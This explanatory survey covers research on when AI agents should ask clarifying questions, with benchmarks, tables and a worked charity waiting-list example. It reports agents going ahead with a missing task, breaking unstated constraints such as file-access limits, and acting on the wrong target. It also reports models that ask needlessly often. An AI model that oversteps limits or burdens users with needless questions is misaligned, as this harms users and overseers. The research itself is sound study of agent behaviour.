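When users could correct REVOIR, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation with the most generous allowance for long messages, and users made 1.3 corrections. The rival methods either asked more questions in total or relied on corrections without asking fewer questions.

In the second test, ADAPT, an assistant has to make breakfast in a text simulation of a kitchen with more than 230 objects. It cooks for one of 16 invented people, each with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". The score is the share of applicable preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies.

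| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44% | 9.8 |
| Always ask | 52% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, no example profiles | 52% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 59% | 2.1 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

These figures are for people whose profiles the trained or prompted systems could have seen beforehand. For new people, REVOIR with examples satisfied 56% of preferences, compared with 43% for the fine-tuned policy, a model that had received extra training in asking questions. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions, and it had to ask them all before starting to cook, while the other systems could ask as they went along.

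General reasoning ability did not replace the calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning with action, and varied how much reasoning the model could do. Above the "low" setting, the model requested very few clarifications, and its answers did not improve consistently. It probably spent the extra reasoning on improving its answer to the reading it had already chosen. More reasoning about the waiting list could likewise produce a well-formatted spreadsheet in the wrong order.

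Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was allowed to reason but not to ask, and it beat the methods that asked questions because it tended to cover many readings at once. Its reply about Santa, for example, listed the actors from four versions. The judge did not penalize length as long as the answer stayed on topic. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar pattern among people in another experiment, where a bartender hears "What drinks do you have?" When there were only a few drinks, people who didn't know the customer's taste tended to list them all. When there were more, they were more willing to ask. The charity's assistant could easily prepare three waiting lists, one for each reading, and let the director choose, but this would be impractical with three hundred readings.

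Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing animals, diagnosing patients from real medical chats, recommending flights and shopping online. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions, with prompts that told the model to ask when necessary, and with confidence thresholds tuned for each task. They report that the rule, without tuning, matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions.

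Two conversations show why a confidence threshold works poorly. Each question deducted 0.05 points, while a correct diagnosis earned 10 and a correct animal earned 1. In the medical case, the model was 90% confident after nine questions that the diagnosis was irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. A 90% threshold would have ended the questions there, but Dong and colleagues' rule continued to thirteen and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation. In the animal game, their rule stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the threshold method took seventeen questions to reach the same answer.

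The rule did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In a separate comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, it won at the three lowest penalties and lost at the two highest. At 0.20 points per question it scored −0.96, while a system that asked nothing scored 0. Its estimates of how much questions would help were evidently too high. Without good estimates, the formula doesn't guarantee that a question is worth its penalty.

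### The reading that is not on the list

The assistant has been weighing two readings, but the director might have wanted a lottery. Suppose the real probabilities are 0.72 for date order, 0.18 for need and 0.1 for a lottery, and that every mistake scores 0 again. The assistant still calculates that acting is worth 8 and asking is worth 10, but sorting by date is actually worth 7.2. If it asks "Longest wait or greatest need?", a director who wanted a lottery will probably pick one of the two, so asking is worth 9 on average. A question that also mentioned the lottery would be worth 10.

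If asking deducts 1 point, the assistant asks and expects a net 9 points, but it gets 8 on average. If asking deducts 2.5 points, it doesn't ask, because it calculates that its question would add only 2, although a question with all three options would have added 2.8. Neither loss shows up in the calculation, because both depend on a possibility it leaves out.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in robots. A robot can keep track of its uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct and still go wrong, because it doesn't allow for all of them being wrong. In one example, a woman pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her. The robot's hypotheses don't include distance from people. Because the push also changed its distance from the table, the robot learns to move closer to the table.

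The assistant may also fail to notice that its list is missing the right interpretation. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot with the wrong hypotheses may explain a person's behavior fairly well and mistake the remaining mismatch for slight noise. The risk grows with richer sets of hypotheses because one of them nearly always fits. If the director settles for need because nobody mentioned a lottery, her answer fits the need-first reading perfectly, and the assistant becomes certain that this reading is correct.

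Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defines the value of becoming aware of a possibility one had not considered, and proves that this value and the value of information add up to a constant. So the more someone would gain from discovering the missing possibility, the less they gain from information about the ones they already know. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that free information can make decisions worse on average for a person who is unaware of some possibilities, because they may misinterpret what they learn. This cannot happen in the standard theory of the value of information.

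REVOIR has some protection because it can ask open questions and its model can propose new readings after every reply. A director who answers "neither, draw lots" will get a lottery added to the list. In the tests, the simulated user also said "That is irrelevant" when a question didn't apply to its intent, a useful hint that something was missing. But real people often just choose from the options they are given. Dong and colleagues limit the answers to yes or no or a set of choices to keep the calculation manageable, which leaves less room for the user to object.

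### Where the numbers come from

Even a fairly complete set of readings depends on how somebody divides up the possibilities. In the kitchen, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried two versions of REVOIR with the same language model and the same rule for asking. One weighed six complete profiles of what a person might like, and the other weighed 16 separate preferences. Without example profiles, the first satisfied about 35% of seen people's preferences, no better than an ordinary model, and the second satisfied about 50%. The second version's prompt suggested areas to consider, including cooking method, condiments, drinks and dietary restrictions, and told the model not to stop there. But if a person cared most about wasting no food, the model would have to think of that itself.

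The probabilities matter just as much. If the score stays at −20 and the penalty for asking at 3, but the assistant is 92% sure of date order instead of 80%, the question is worth only 2.4. That is less than the penalty, so the assistant sorts by date without asking. But its confidence may be little more than a habit from training. Dong and colleagues found their models' confidence reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diagnoses, where mistakes matter more.

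Lazarski and Fisac show how a strong starting belief can outweigh the user's actions. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The next block can go on top or at the side. Both placements suit the first shape, but only the side suits the second. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as someone working alone would. If the person wants the second shape and the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the first, it still favors the first after either placement and finishes the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac fix this by having the robot treat each move as a deliberate signal. A director can give a much stronger signal by speaking, but only about matters she knows are in doubt.

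Values enter most obviously through the scores. The −20 applied to passing over the neediest. If it applied instead to the opposite mistake, sorting by need when the director meant date order, the question would again be worth 2, less than the 3 points deducted for asking, so the assistant wouldn't ask. Choosing which mistake to penalize means deciding whether it is worse to fail a mother in a car or to break faith with a couple who have waited six years. People who disagree about "fairly" disagree about that choice. In the assistance game, the penalty should be the director's own, but the assistant has to guess it before asking her anything.

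In the experiments, the researchers and their language models supplied the scores. Dong and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for correctly identifying an animal. Few people would dispute that the diagnosis should score higher, but the ten-to-one ratio has no medical basis, and it determines how many questions a patient has to answer. Only correct diagnoses earn points, so mistaking appendicitis for constipation scores the same as the reverse. The kitchen test weights every preference equally, so serving the drinks late counts as much as using dairy milk, even for somebody with an allergy.

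When REVOIR answers questions, a language model scores each draft, with instructions to check that it addresses the reading and to penalise omissions heavily. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people check the related judge that marked the final answers. The judge agreed with them in 41 of the 57 comparisons where a person preferred one answer. That level of agreement is respectable for trivia, but nobody has run the same check on value judgments, such as whether a damp flat is worse than a car.

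REVOIR lets users configure the penalty for asking. In the question-answering tests, they do this by setting how many words they are willing to read and write per message, which were 100 and 50 in the main runs. A message within the limit has no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 point at twice the limit. Length is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much effort a question takes to answer. "Longest wait or greatest need?" is only five words, so it would carry no penalty, though the director might have to call a board meeting to answer it. In the kitchen, each question carried a flat penalty of 0.0005, mainly to keep the assistant from asking forever.

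The burden of a question also depends on what else the person is doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy human. They count separately the interruption, the time the person takes to answer, and the delay while a task waits. They prove that no ranking calculated for each agent separately can be optimal, because one agent's question holds up the others'. If the director also has agents handling repairs and a grant application, the waiting-list assistant can't calculate the burden of its question without knowing what those agents need. Each agent can also search the records before asking. A failed search makes the next one less promising, so at some point the assistant should stop searching the board's minutes and ask.

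Even a benchmark that compares assistants has to decide how much asking should count against them. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score whole conversations by whether the assistant identified the user's intent, then subtract points for the text it produced and for unhelpful questions. Llama 4 Scout identified the intent 80% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 73%, but DeepSeek scored much higher overall, 0.61 to 0.44, because it was brief. The deduction for text is based on the assistant's words and doesn't measure the user's effort. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may call for a different balance, with more confirmation.

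### Whether the principal can check the numbers

A defender of these methods can accept all of this and reply that the judgments are at least explicit. The director can find the −20 and change it, whereas nobody can find where an assistant that asks when it "feels unsure" has weighed the mother against the couple. If she changed the value to −5, the question would be worth exactly 3, and an assistant would no longer ask if the cost of asking were 3. A confidence threshold makes the judgments much less explicit, because it combines beliefs, stakes and cost in one figure. In Dong and colleagues' comparisons, the best threshold changed with the cost of a question, so anyone relying on one would have to keep retuning it without knowing which of the three had changed.

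The reply holds for the two-column table, but a working system has many more numbers. With five readings and five candidate questions, REVOIR simulates 25 answers before each decision and rescores the readings after each one. The model also writes itself a one-sentence reason for its scores, but nothing guarantees that the reason explains them. Answering the question would take the director less time than reading all this.

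Setting the numbers herself is not easy either. "How many points do we lose if we wrongly pass over the neediest household?" is a harder question than "Longest wait or greatest need?", and somebody has to word it. Setting them is worthwhile mainly when the same answer will serve for many instructions, as it may at a charity that reorders its list every month. The experiments don't show how well people would do this, because the researchers chose the numbers, and the simulated users had fixed intents and did not have to decide how bad a mistake would be.

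A short summary might give the director most of the benefit. In the worked example, the assistant should ask under either scoring if the deduction for asking is less than 2, and act under either if it is more than 6. The penalty changes the decision only when the deduction is between 2 and 6, so the assistant could show her the penalty as the only number. It would also have to show her the list of readings, since changing the penalty won't reveal a missing lottery.

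## Coding and planning agents given incomplete instructions

An agent can ask a question without calculating its value, but it first has to notice that something is missing. Researchers often study this with coding tasks, because software tests can check the result. They remove some details from a complete task description, then give the agent the shortened version and a simulated user the full one. The agent can ask the user questions or go ahead without asking. Researchers also test the agent with the full description, and with the shortened one and nobody to ask. Comparing the three results shows how much the missing details mattered and how much of the loss the agent's questions recovered.

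### Whether agents notice the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. The language model GPT-4o shortened every report, keeping the technical terms but dropping much of the detail, such as code and error messages. GPT-4o also played the person who had filed the report. For this role it was given the full text and told which files needed changing, and it had to say "I don't have that information" about anything else.

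Without instructions about asking questions, the six models tested almost never asked any, even when a report was severely incomplete. The experimenters then gave the agents full and shortened reports at random, with prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The neutral prompt allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest described asking as critical to success. A good agent would ask about the shortened reports but not the full ones.

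| Model | Neutral prompt: asked when incomplete / complete | Strong prompt: asked when incomplete / complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 came close with the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and DeepSeek asked less with stronger prompting. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it does about as well as Sonnet 4 when reports are complete. The figures cover only the first three turns of each run, but models that hadn't asked by then rarely recovered.

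Sonnet 4 failed to ask for clarification on 44% of incomplete reports, and a change in the prompt cut that to 18%. Developers usually write that part of the prompt, so their wording may determine whether the agent consults the user at all.

These models are old now, but newer ones also go ahead when they shouldn't. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced only the task description with "xxxx" and told the agents they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol still took another action in 81% of its responses in the household tasks, 37% in the science tasks and 95% in the shopping tasks. Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing and then carried on.

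The agent's surroundings seem to explain much of this. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the next step was obvious from the situation, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but in only 29% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. Liu and colleagues suspect that training contributes, because a model can often predict the next step in a recorded example without reading the task. As they trained seven models on such examples, the models' attention to the task description generally fell. Similarly, the charity's assistant could open a spreadsheet with a complete column of application dates and use them without asking.

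### How much the answers recover

*Ambig-SWE* tested how much answers help by requiring agents to ask questions. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full reports, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku about 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. Every model did significantly better than when it had nobody to ask, but significantly worse than when it had the full report from the start. Because asking was compulsory, these figures show what a user could gain from questions. An agent that decided for itself whether to ask would deliver less.

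The better models also asked differently. The Sonnet models searched the code first and asked about what they couldn't find, so Sonnet 4 needed about four questions per task while Qwen needed six to learn roughly as much. Haiku used the same three-question template for every problem. DeepSeek often asked about details of the program's internals that the person reporting the fault was unlikely to know.

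In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent work on the code while another read the record of its work and looked for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of shortened SWE-bench tasks, while a single agent doing both jobs solved 61.2%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports success rates of 54.8% with no questions allowed and 70.4% with complete instructions. The single agent therefore recovered about two fifths of the loss from incomplete instructions, and the pair recovered nearly all of it.

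The pair was also good at choosing when to ask. Calculated from the percentages in the blog post, it asked nothing on 156 of the 500 tasks and solved 120 of them, while the agent that couldn't ask solved 121 of the same tasks. On the other 344, the pair solved 227 and the agent that couldn't ask solved about 153. Asking more didn't help further. When the pair ran on another model, Kimi K2.6, it asked on 87% of tasks instead of 69%, with nearly nine questions each time instead of three, but it solved the same share, 69.4%.

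The weak claim about asking holds up well for missing facts. A person who files an incomplete report is more likely to get the fix she wanted from an agent that asks. But agents still can't reliably tell when they need to ask. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested newer models on a different set of coding tasks, reports that the method from *Ask or Assume?* still often misses necessary questions.

### The model, its software and the user's patience

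*LHAW* compared five models on three kinds of work after removing one or two pieces of information from each task. Each model had a tool for asking the user questions, and the table shows the share of runs in which each model used it.

| Model | Using online tools | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
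| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

A language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked any, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too few, in 31% of such runs compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. But asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate at code repair from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79% of the code tasks without asking, and access to the question tool did not improve its success rate. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much depends on how the user values her time, which *LHAW* does not measure.

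Users have some control over the agent's threshold for asking. In another experiment, one version of the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer. A second version said that she was very busy and that the agent should interrupt her only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the number of questions fell from 266 with the first version to 124 with the second. The improvement from asking, measured by the share of intermediate steps completed, fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. Even with the second prompt, the agent still decides what counts as a failure.

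How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that manages what the model sees and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* paired each of five models with each of four harnesses. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Mostly because of NullClaw, the rate varied more between harnesses than between models. A company that switches harnesses could therefore change how often its agents consult users, perhaps without meaning to.

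Similar tests can give very different rates. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* ran 300 sessions on a selection of *LHAW*'s office tasks, again with a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, all far below the rates in the table. The gap is so large that it would be unwise to predict from either test how often an agent will ask in a real office.

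### Limits that nobody mentioned

Agents seem least likely to ask what they must not do. *AM-Bench* separates a task's goal from its constraints, such as which files are off limits and which actions need approval. For example, the full version of one scheduling task forbids access to certain material, and another version omits that prohibition.

When the experimenters removed constraints like this one, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full instructions. They complied with the constraints in only 4.7% of runs, and never did both in the same run. Although it is hard to blame an agent for breaking a rule it never saw, the agents could have asked about missing constraints and rarely did.

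The experimenters didn't answer the agents' questions, but estimated the effect of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it did with full instructions. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. A missing goal tends to stop the work, whereas an agent can break an unstated constraint and finish the job without finding out. An unrecorded promise to the couple on the waiting list would be such a constraint.

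*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on tasks that involved running and updating software systems and drew on real incidents. The experimenters varied how clear the intention was, how clearly the instruction identified its target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Unclear targets accounted for most of the cases in which agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs that the damage could spread widely had only a weak effect on what the agents did, whereas people in the kitchen experiments of Tsvilodub and colleagues were more inclined to ask when a mistake could do more damage.

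### When an answer comes too late

A question loses value as the work goes on, because the agent may have to undo what it has already done. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by preventing the agent from asking and supplying the missing information at fixed points. The next table shows the results when the goal was the missing information. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

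| When the agent learned the goal | Using online tools | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 86% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

In the online-tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% the information was useless. Information about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway. According to the study's summary, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The study's own code-repair results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still did much better than those that never learned it. Every late answer in the code tasks led to better results than no answer, though the variation between rows probably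 means little because only 18 altered tasks were used.

The difference may come from how easily an agent can correct a mistake. The online-tool tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so a wrong start used up much of the run, while a coding agent can often still rewrite a function near the end.

When agents could choose when to ask, they asked later than is ideal for questions about goals. In the 300 office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. Good timing also requires knowing which kind of information is missing. "Fairly" expresses part of the director's goal, so the assistant should ask about it early, but it can wait to ask about the tie-breaking rule until it finds a tie.

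### Which questions are worth asking

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to write clarifying questions for a coding agent before it starts work. They first examined which missing details were associated with failure across 700 shortened reports. Missing error messages and similar evidence had the strongest association, and missing descriptions of what the program should do had a weaker one, but the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. They also compared questions that could be answered from the full reports with questions that couldn't. Users can easily answer "Which Python version?" but usually find "What is the middleware execution order?" harder.

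CLARITI's training rewarded questions that users could answer, that concerned the more important kinds of information, and that weren't repetitive or generic. On 250 tasks, the coding agent solved 22.4% without questions and 41.6% with the full report. It solved 35.6% when GPT-5 wrote an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% when CLARITI wrote 3.0. That is a difference of only three tasks, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%, only slightly higher than without questions.

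One user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the fault, and the software versions, all of which most users could supply.

However, CLARITI's training reflects its makers' judgment about what matters. They chose to judge questions by test results, and errors had a stronger association with passing the tests, so questions about errors received more than three times the weight of questions about what the program should do. CLARITI accordingly devoted 26% of its questions to errors, compared with GPT-5's 10%, and 17% to the desired behavior, compared with GPT-5's 22%. This weighting is sensible for repairing faults, but it steers the conversation towards what users can report rather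 than what they want.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, use planning problems that a computer can solve, so they don't have to estimate which facts matter. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks, such as planning routes and assigning staff. An operator, either a person or a simulated user, knows facts that the agent's records lack. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, the first must return by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it must return by 10:00, which changes the best plan. The second vehicle's 10:40 return deadline sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same without it.

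Tang and colleagues define the value of a fact as the worst loss an agent might suffer without it, if it chooses the safest plan available:

Value of a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. The value is 0 if the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true. Unlike the calculations that weigh each reading by its probability, this one doesn't require an estimate of how likely the fact is to be true.

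Alarming facts can be worthless by this measure. In a candy-blending task, correcting an outdated price for glucose syrup lowers the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking. The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. The first vehicle's return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, and 0.007 to one that knows everything else the operator knows.

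Current models are poor at distinguishing facts that would change the plan from similar facts that wouldn't. Models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the lookalikes. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts it needed. It planned well when it knew every fact, with an average loss of 0.03. When it had to ask, its first plans had an average loss of 0.60, and 58% of them were unworkable.

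The test's rules may make asking questions harder than it would be at work. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, because a general question such as "Any other constraints?" would otherwise reveal every hidden fact at once. A real dispatcher might well answer that question, at least in part.

### What people leave out

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions with Ask2Decide. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would correct it. A simulated user that hadn't been adjusted to behave like a person left out the fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. The people's replies were also about a third shorter than the simulated user's.

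These percentages describe how people reacted to a wrong plan, and people may reveal more when they answer a direct question. The participants were also reading from notes about invented situations, so a real dispatcher responsible for her own drivers might say more or less than they did. Simulated users don't always make the agent look better. With one planning agent on 22 tasks, 48.5% of first plans were unworkable with the ordinary simulated user, compared with 32.9% with people, but the simulated user led to slightly fewer unworkable final plans.

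Still, most of the coding experiments rely on simulated users that answer promptly and stick to the point. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Suppose the director glances at a list sorted by date, says "No, that's not right", and goes back to her phone call. The assistant now knows that she didn't want date order, but it still has to find out whether she wanted the list ordered by need or by lottery.

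### Tests with an answer in the file

*Ambig-SWE* uses artificially incomplete reports instead of ones that people really left incomplete, because the real ones have no complete version to compare the results with. Real incomplete reports also tend to keep more code, error messages and links than the artificial ones. The experimenters know the right answer because they removed it from the report, and the agent succeeds by recovering it.

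Even the full version of a task's instructions may not determine which solution is correct. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked for coding tasks whose tests require details missing from the description. Its method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, on which several of these experiments are based, and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. When the tests were relaxed, 61% of 2,186 previously rejected fixes to the flagged tasks passed. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of other coding benchmarks, examines two tasks whose instructions each have two coherent readings. In each, the official solution happens to follow one of them. An agent could ask the simulated user about such a detail and learn nothing, because the full version doesn't contain it either.

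Most of the experiments also deal with missing facts rather than words that people understand differently. *LHAW* excludes requests with several valid readings, but it finds that vague wording can be harder for agents than missing information. An agent given a vague phrase such as "the file" often makes a confident wrong guess, whereas it might have stopped to ask if the detail had been left out entirely. "Fairly" carries the same risk because the director's sentence looks complete.

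*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests ambiguous words. One task tells the agent to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order, while CodeLlama sorted the items by ID in ascending order. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, agents solved 89% of the clarified tasks but only 6.7% of those with an ambiguous term, even fewer than when a goal or premise was missing. But "organize" in the *ClarEval* task still has a correct meaning, which the simulated user knows.

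A researcher could build a similar test from the waiting list by changing "Reorder the list by greatest need" to "Reorder the list fairly" and giving a simulated director a card with the original wording. This would show whether the assistant notices the ambiguity and asks about it. It would not cover a director who has never decided what "fairly" means, or a board that disagrees about it. It would also give full marks to an assistant that offered only waiting time and need as possible meanings, because need is the answer on the card.

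## Chat and research assistants that notice ambiguity but answer anyway

A coding agent that doesn't ask for clarification may not have noticed that anything was missing. Experimenters can check this more directly with chat assistants. They can give a model a question, see whether it asks for clarification, and separately have it judge whether the question is ambiguous. If the model judges a question ambiguous but answers it without comment in ordinary use, something other than a failure to notice the ambiguity explains why it didn't ask.

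### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) made this comparison with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection based on real web searches. Human annotators had found several readings for 575 questions and only one for the other 425. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

In one setting, the models simply answered the questions. In another, they judged whether each question was ambiguous, following a prompt that defined the term and asked them to list the interpretations. For the third part, a separate model went through the ordinary responses and marked whether each one answered, refused or asked for clarification. The ten models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and included versions of Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5, so all of them are old by now. Six of them show the pattern:

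| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous / clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous / clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% / 61.9% | 0.5% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% / 51.8% | 0.3% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% / 68.2% | 1.9% / 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% / 61.6% | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% / 30.4% | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% / 5.9% | 0.5% / 0% |

GPT-4.1 recognized three quarters of the ambiguous questions but asked about only two of the 575. Noticing was clearly not the main obstacle.

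Some of these models, though, could barely distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also called 68% of the clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with a gap of about 24 percentage points each. The prompt may have encouraged false alarms, since its definition of ambiguity covered any question that could refer to different time periods or contexts, and most questions can be read that way with enough effort. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever GPT-4.1 labeled a question ambiguous would have done so for more than half of the clear questions. Some reluctance to ask is therefore sensible, but a 0.3% rate of asking is too low to be a considered compromise.

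Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, as many chat assistants now do for themselves. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. But the models that had asked clarifying questions most often asked them less. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages often made ambiguity harder for the models to recognize, even though they could have revealed further readings. GPT-4o recognized 62% of ambiguous questions with the passages, down from 80% without them. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat relevant passages as a sign that the question has an answer. An old policy handbook that describes date order might likewise make the meaning of "fairly" look settled to the charity's assistant.

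The models also identified different ambiguities than human annotators did. They tended to flag names shared by two people or things, while annotators more often flagged scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. So even a model that asks more often might not ask about the ambiguity that matters to the user.

### Stating an assumption instead

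An assistant can also answer and say which reading it chose. Su and Cardie's categories don't separate this from an ordinary answer, but Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) count it separately in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They studied deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations.

Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out by collecting the queries that three junior researchers sent to one such agent over two weeks. When a report disappointed the junior researchers, they rewrote the query and tried again. In 176 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. The most common omissions were scope, such as a period or population (45%), precise terminology (37%), and preferences about the answer (33%). Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three benchmarks and tested three agents on them.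 They sorted each response by whether the agent asked a clarifying question, stated an assumption, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. The table shows the results on two of the benchmarks for queries with all three kinds of detail removed.

| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
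| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than the older chat models, but mainly when a query had lost nearly all its specific details. When only the scope was missing, it asked in 1.7% of runs on ResearchQA and never on the other two benchmarks. DR Tulu's public version doesn't support follow-up messages, which may explain its results. Wen and colleagues did not test closed commercial research systems, which may ask more.

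On ResearchQA, each agent's score for meeting the original need fell by at least 60% when all three kinds of detail were missing, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly. A reader could therefore check every citation in such a report without discovering that it answers the wrong question. One query was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score halved.

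Stating the assumption would at least let the reader know which question the report answers, and it lets the work continue while the principal is busy. If the charity's assistant writes "I took fairly to mean longest wait first" at the top of the new list, the director can see both the rule and its result. She may realize that she cares more about need only when she finds the mother from the car in fortieth place. An abstract question about rules might not have led her to realize this.

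In the earlier worked example, the director noticed half the wrong lists, and a question was worth asking only if asking it lost less than 1.1 points. If the note raises her chance of noticing to nine in ten, acting is worth about 9.6 points out of 10, and the limit falls to 0.4. A good note makes most questions unnecessary when the list is a draft that she will read.

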